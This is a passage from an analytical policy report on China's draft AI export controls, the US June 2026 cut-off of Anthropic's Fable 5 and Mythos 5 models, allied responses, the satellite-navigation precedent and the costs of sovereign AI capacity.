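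The registration duty would have applied to that sale, because it covers cases where a technology's owner comes under foreign control. The draft list also has a category for agents. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who also talk about preventing an outflow of core technologies. That aim would also explain the exemption for hosted services, which earn money abroad while the technology stays in China.

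The announcement is less suited to keeping talented people in China. It does not require engineers to register when they take jobs in California, even though they bring their knowledge of how to train models with them.

### Whether open releases have slowed

So far there is little sign that the draft controls have restrained the release of model weights. On October 22, six days after the announcement, the account 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open releases and overseas licensing. The account has an interest in reassuring people, and it did not identify the models. Still, it is unlikely to have invented the open releases, since anyone can check whether a model is available for download.

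Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because it is above the parameter threshold. Moonshot announced the model on October 24, eight days after the registration duty began, and promised to release the weights by November 4. That 11-day gap matches the one between K3's launch and the release of its weights in July. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights, and British government testers have since evaluated them.

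Registration may affect what developers release more than when they release it. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, and the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code. No evidence connects the two. Moonshot must have started work on the model before October 16, but the ministries had consulted leading companies about the draft months earlier, so Moonshot might have known what it would contain.

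The effect could also be greater for models that find software flaws than for very large models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is far below the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3's weights are already public, but a successor of any size might need a license as a tool for discovering vulnerabilities.

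This evidence covers only a few weeks under a temporary rule. It also can't show whether a developer has decided to keep a model closed, because developers have no reason to announce that they have dropped a release. Even so, the prediction that Beijing would close its most capable models, which MacCarthy described in July as the direction of policy, has not come true.

An American approval list gives defenders a head start, which ends when the strongest open-weight models catch up. Chinese companies publish those models, so Beijing could lengthen the head start by refusing to license new releases, which no American rule can do. The draft Chinese controls would hardly change its length.

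### What users of Chinese models should expect

Many American companies would be affected if the releases stopped. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, DoorDash, the search company Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor among the users of Chinese models. He also cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try different models, so the share across all businesses is likely lower.

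The draft would affect these users differently depending on how they get the model. A company that has downloaded K3 can keep using it whatever the ministries decide, and keeping its own copy would protect it if a hosting site removed the file. The draft doesn't cover companies that use a Chinese developer's API. Foreign customers who want a private copy of a closed model on their own servers are the most exposed, since their supplier would need an ordinary license and might not get one.

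For everyone else, the risk is that future versions may not be available. Existing models will keep working, which may be enough for a customer-service department. A small security firm that uses GLM-5.3 to look for flaws has more to lose, because attackers will move on to better tools. In July, Gradient Flow advised readers not to take every future release for granted, and that is still sensible advice. Building a product that can run on a second model, and testing one now, costs fairly little. One option is the open model that Meta released in October and called the best in America, according to Caixin.

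## Allied governments and companies after the June 2026 cut-off

The US order of June 12 cut off customers everywhere, including in allied countries, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. China's draft, by contrast, would let foreigners use hosted Chinese models. G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the US order, with AI already on the agenda.

### What foreign users lost

The evidence of damage abroad is thin and mostly anecdotal. The most specific complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order and, according to HSF Kramer, alleges that its Canadian teams' loss of access significantly affected its business. Legion has an obvious reason to stress the harm. Woodward and Rogoyski write that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks, and that customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. They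 don't name any of the businesses. Few companies can have come to depend on Fable 5, because it had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working.

The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because Project Glasswing's partners abroad lost it too. The exemption of June 26 covered only American institutions, so foreign institutions had to wait longer. The main reports don't name any hospital or utility that suffered an attack as a result, but this is weak evidence that none did, because organizations rarely disclose their weaknesses.

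### What allies asked for and what they got

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that buyers would stay away from American models if "you can just flip the switch" overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that he also called it a "good thing" that American officials recognized the dangers of such models but criticized their response as "strictly nationalist".

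European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier argued that the United States should not treat trusted partners this way. The timing was awkward for people in Brussels who favored close ties with Washington. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals.

In the same week, though, these governments were asking for more access to American models. Britain requested an exemption from the order, but Washington refused. Macron discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). At the summit's opening dinner, several delegations spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a plan to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies,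 use the most advanced models, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. Macron's threat not to buy may therefore have been partly a bargaining position. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Fortune (2026) that Macron was trying to play China off against the United States.

The talks appear to have produced no public agreement guaranteeing allies access. Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1, but when NATO met in Ankara a week later, the United States still decided which allies could use the strongest cyber models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). Even American companies found the rules for trusted partners hard to follow, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

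Britain did get one concession. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had reversed that position by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and developers may again give the institute early access. The concession covers only government testing and gives no British bank or hospital a right to use the models. It also may not last, since the White House had changed its position within about two weeks.

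Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that a firmer guarantee would contain published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. They compare it to the assurances countries seek over energy and defense supplies.

### The satellite-navigation precedent

Governments have built costly substitutes for an American service before. GPS receivers calculate their position from signals sent by US military satellites. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so positions could be off by about 100 meters. It then stopped but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis.

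Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make both rivals and allies build their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars:

| System | Owner | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| GLONASS | Russia | Complete in 1995, mostly out of service by 2001, complete again in 2011 |
| BeiDou | China | Regional service in 2012, worldwide service in 2020 |
| Galileo | European Union | Approved in 2002, first services in 2016 |

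Galileo had cost roughly €10 billion by the time its first services began, and press estimates put BeiDou at about $10 billion.

Europe approved Galileo two years after the United States had restored full accuracy to civilian GPS. It kept building the system even after the United States announced in 2007 that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. The return of Fable 5 less than three weeks after the June cut-off might do equally little to reassure people.

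Fear of being cut off from GPS was only one reason for building rival systems. Europe also wanted work for its space industry. Russia and China needed guidance for weapons they might one day use against American forces, so no promise from Washington would have satisfied them. Most phones now use GPS alongside other systems, so GPS has kept its users, but the United States has lost much of its power to deny the service.

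### Why a frontier model is harder to duplicate

A navigation system has a fairly fixed goal. Once Galileo could locate a car to within a few meters, it was good enough for most drivers, regardless of what the Americans did next. In AI, the frontier keeps moving, and catching up costs more each year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020.

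Suppose a government budgets for a training run that would match today's best model, but needs five years to build the data centers and hire the staff. If training costs grow 2.4 times a year, matching the best model by then will cost about 80 times the original budget. If they grow 3.5 times a year, it will cost more than 500 times the budget. Shortages of power, capital and data may already be slowing this growth. But Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system took 14 years from approval to first service, and even much slower growth would ruin an AI program that took that long.

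If better algorithms keep halving the computing requirement every eight months, matching today's best model will take less than 1 percent of the current computing after the same five years. The satellite precedent therefore applies fairly well to a fixed level of ability, such as checking a hospital's code for common flaws, but poorly to keeping up with the best models, which a defender may need against an attacker who has them.

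Other countries also start far behind the United States and China, which control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked models. Clemens Fuest, the president of Germany's ifo Institute, told DW that the United States has 75 percent of AI infrastructure, China 15 percent and Europe less than 5 percent.

In one respect, AI customers are better off than GPS users were in 2000, because anyone can download Kimi K3 as a substitute, while GPS users had no substitute as easy to obtain.

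### What smaller countries can afford

A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size for frontier training in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the center of Britain's public program, draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from these costs that frontier training is out of reach for most states, and that trying would take money from more useful security work.

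They recommend that governments pay for control over how models run:

| Investment | Approximate cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic hardware for running open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws its model |
| Adapting an open model to a national language or field | Under $10 million per model | Commercial developers ignore local needs |
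| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials can't judge or operate what they buy |

The authors made these rough estimates themselves and don't specify how many people the hardware would serve. A quick calculation suggests the lowest figure is plausible for a small service. The large cluster works out at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost $2 million to $3 million. Serving a whole civil service would take many times more.

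Woodward and Rogoyski also advise governments to store the weights themselves. Organizations should use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and regularly practice switching to an open model. If Washington withdrew an American model again, a ministry that had done this could keep working with a weaker one, which may be enough for log analysis or ordinary code review.

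Small countries could afford more computing if they pooled their money. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, part of which would fund four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. Those sites would provide substantial computing for running models, but together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American cluster with about 550,000.

The new data centers would not end the dependence on American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programs in which about 70 percent of projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Europe will also have to import the chips, and Washington already licenses their export. Still, depending on American chips is safer than depending on a hosted American model, because cutting off new chip sales would slow a country's expansion but not disable the chips it already has.

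### Have customers actually moved?

Most of what people cite as a response to the cut-off was under way before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three releases as deliberate answers to the order: Z.ai's GLM-5.2; a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, which Rio de Janeiro's city government published two days after the shutdown; and Fugu Ultra, which the Japanese company Sakana promoted as free of export-control risk. The order may well have influenced the timing and the advertising, but such models take more than a day or two to build, so at least GLM-5.2 and the Rio model must already have been in preparation.

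They also report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among its top models in 2026. But their article came out less than three weeks after the order, so most of the growth must have come before it, and low prices probably explain much of it. They also mention that national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen, but both projects had chosen it in 2025.

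Investment follows a similar pattern. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a SoftBank plan to spend up to €75 billion on data centers in France. The report appeared three days after the order, far too soon for the order to have prompted a plan of that size. The European Commission announced its plans for homegrown AI earlier in June, before the shutdown, and Britain launched a £500 million investment program for domestic AI companies in April.

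Macron promised more money for French AI at the summit, but Newsday's report gives no amount. France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said the suspension would help Europe reduce its dependence, according to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026). Bertuzzi found that European governments were far from agreeing on how much they would pay to do so.

The public accounts don't describe a foreign customer canceling a large contract because of the order, which would be better evidence. Investors also seemed unworried. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told DW in the week after the order that the odds of Anthropic announcing a listing by November had barely changed. The order may still have had an effect, because companies and governments often sign contracts for a year or more, and a customer who adds a second supplier may not tell anyone. Monthly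 figures for each country's use of American and Chinese models, before and after June 12, would help show whether it did.

### Is the power to withdraw access useful?

The episode can also look like a brief scare that did the United States little harm. Fable 5 was back within 19 days, American models still led on cyber tests, and allies kept asking for them.

A country that controls access to advanced AI can ask for concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in a deal for a huge data-center campus. That deal depended mainly on chips, but access to models could be used in the same way. Stanciuc writes that President Trump arrived at the NATO summit with "unusual leverage" because Washington controlled access to the best models.

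The June order was a poor use of that leverage. A threat works only if an ally can keep its access by cooperating, and this order gave allies no conditions to meet. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet British users lost the model on the same evening as everyone else. If cooperation doesn't protect access, an ally has more reason to look for another supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski expect each further cut-off to speed up that search. They also point out that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives the companies a strong reason to oppose another cut-off.

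### Do such controls help China?

James Lewis, writing for the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, argues that the order will mainly encourage foreign competition. Lewis expects customers who lose trust in American suppliers to look elsewhere and doubts they will choose Europe, which leaves China. Lewis also says that China already has the larger share of the global AI market, but gives no source or measure. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues more cautiously that countries may choose Chinese models because Washington could withhold American ones, and that poorer countries already like open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

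For a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta that wants a model nobody can switch off, the strongest candidates are probably Chinese. But relying on future Chinese releases is also risky, because Beijing's draft controls would let it withhold them.

Wider use of Chinese models would not necessarily make Chinese developers more capable. A government that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines may pay Moonshot little or nothing, and doesn't give the company the advanced chips it lacks. China would gain influence, and programmers around the world would build tools that suit its models. China would earn more if foreign customers paid for its hosted services, but those customers would again depend on a foreign provider, which they were trying to avoid.

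The argument is stronger for chips, because blocking sales of American chips can give Chinese chipmakers customers and revenue. For the June order, the argument is still mostly a prediction. Some spending on alternatives would even benefit American companies, since a European government that wants to run a Chinese model in its own data center will probably buy the chips from Nvidia.
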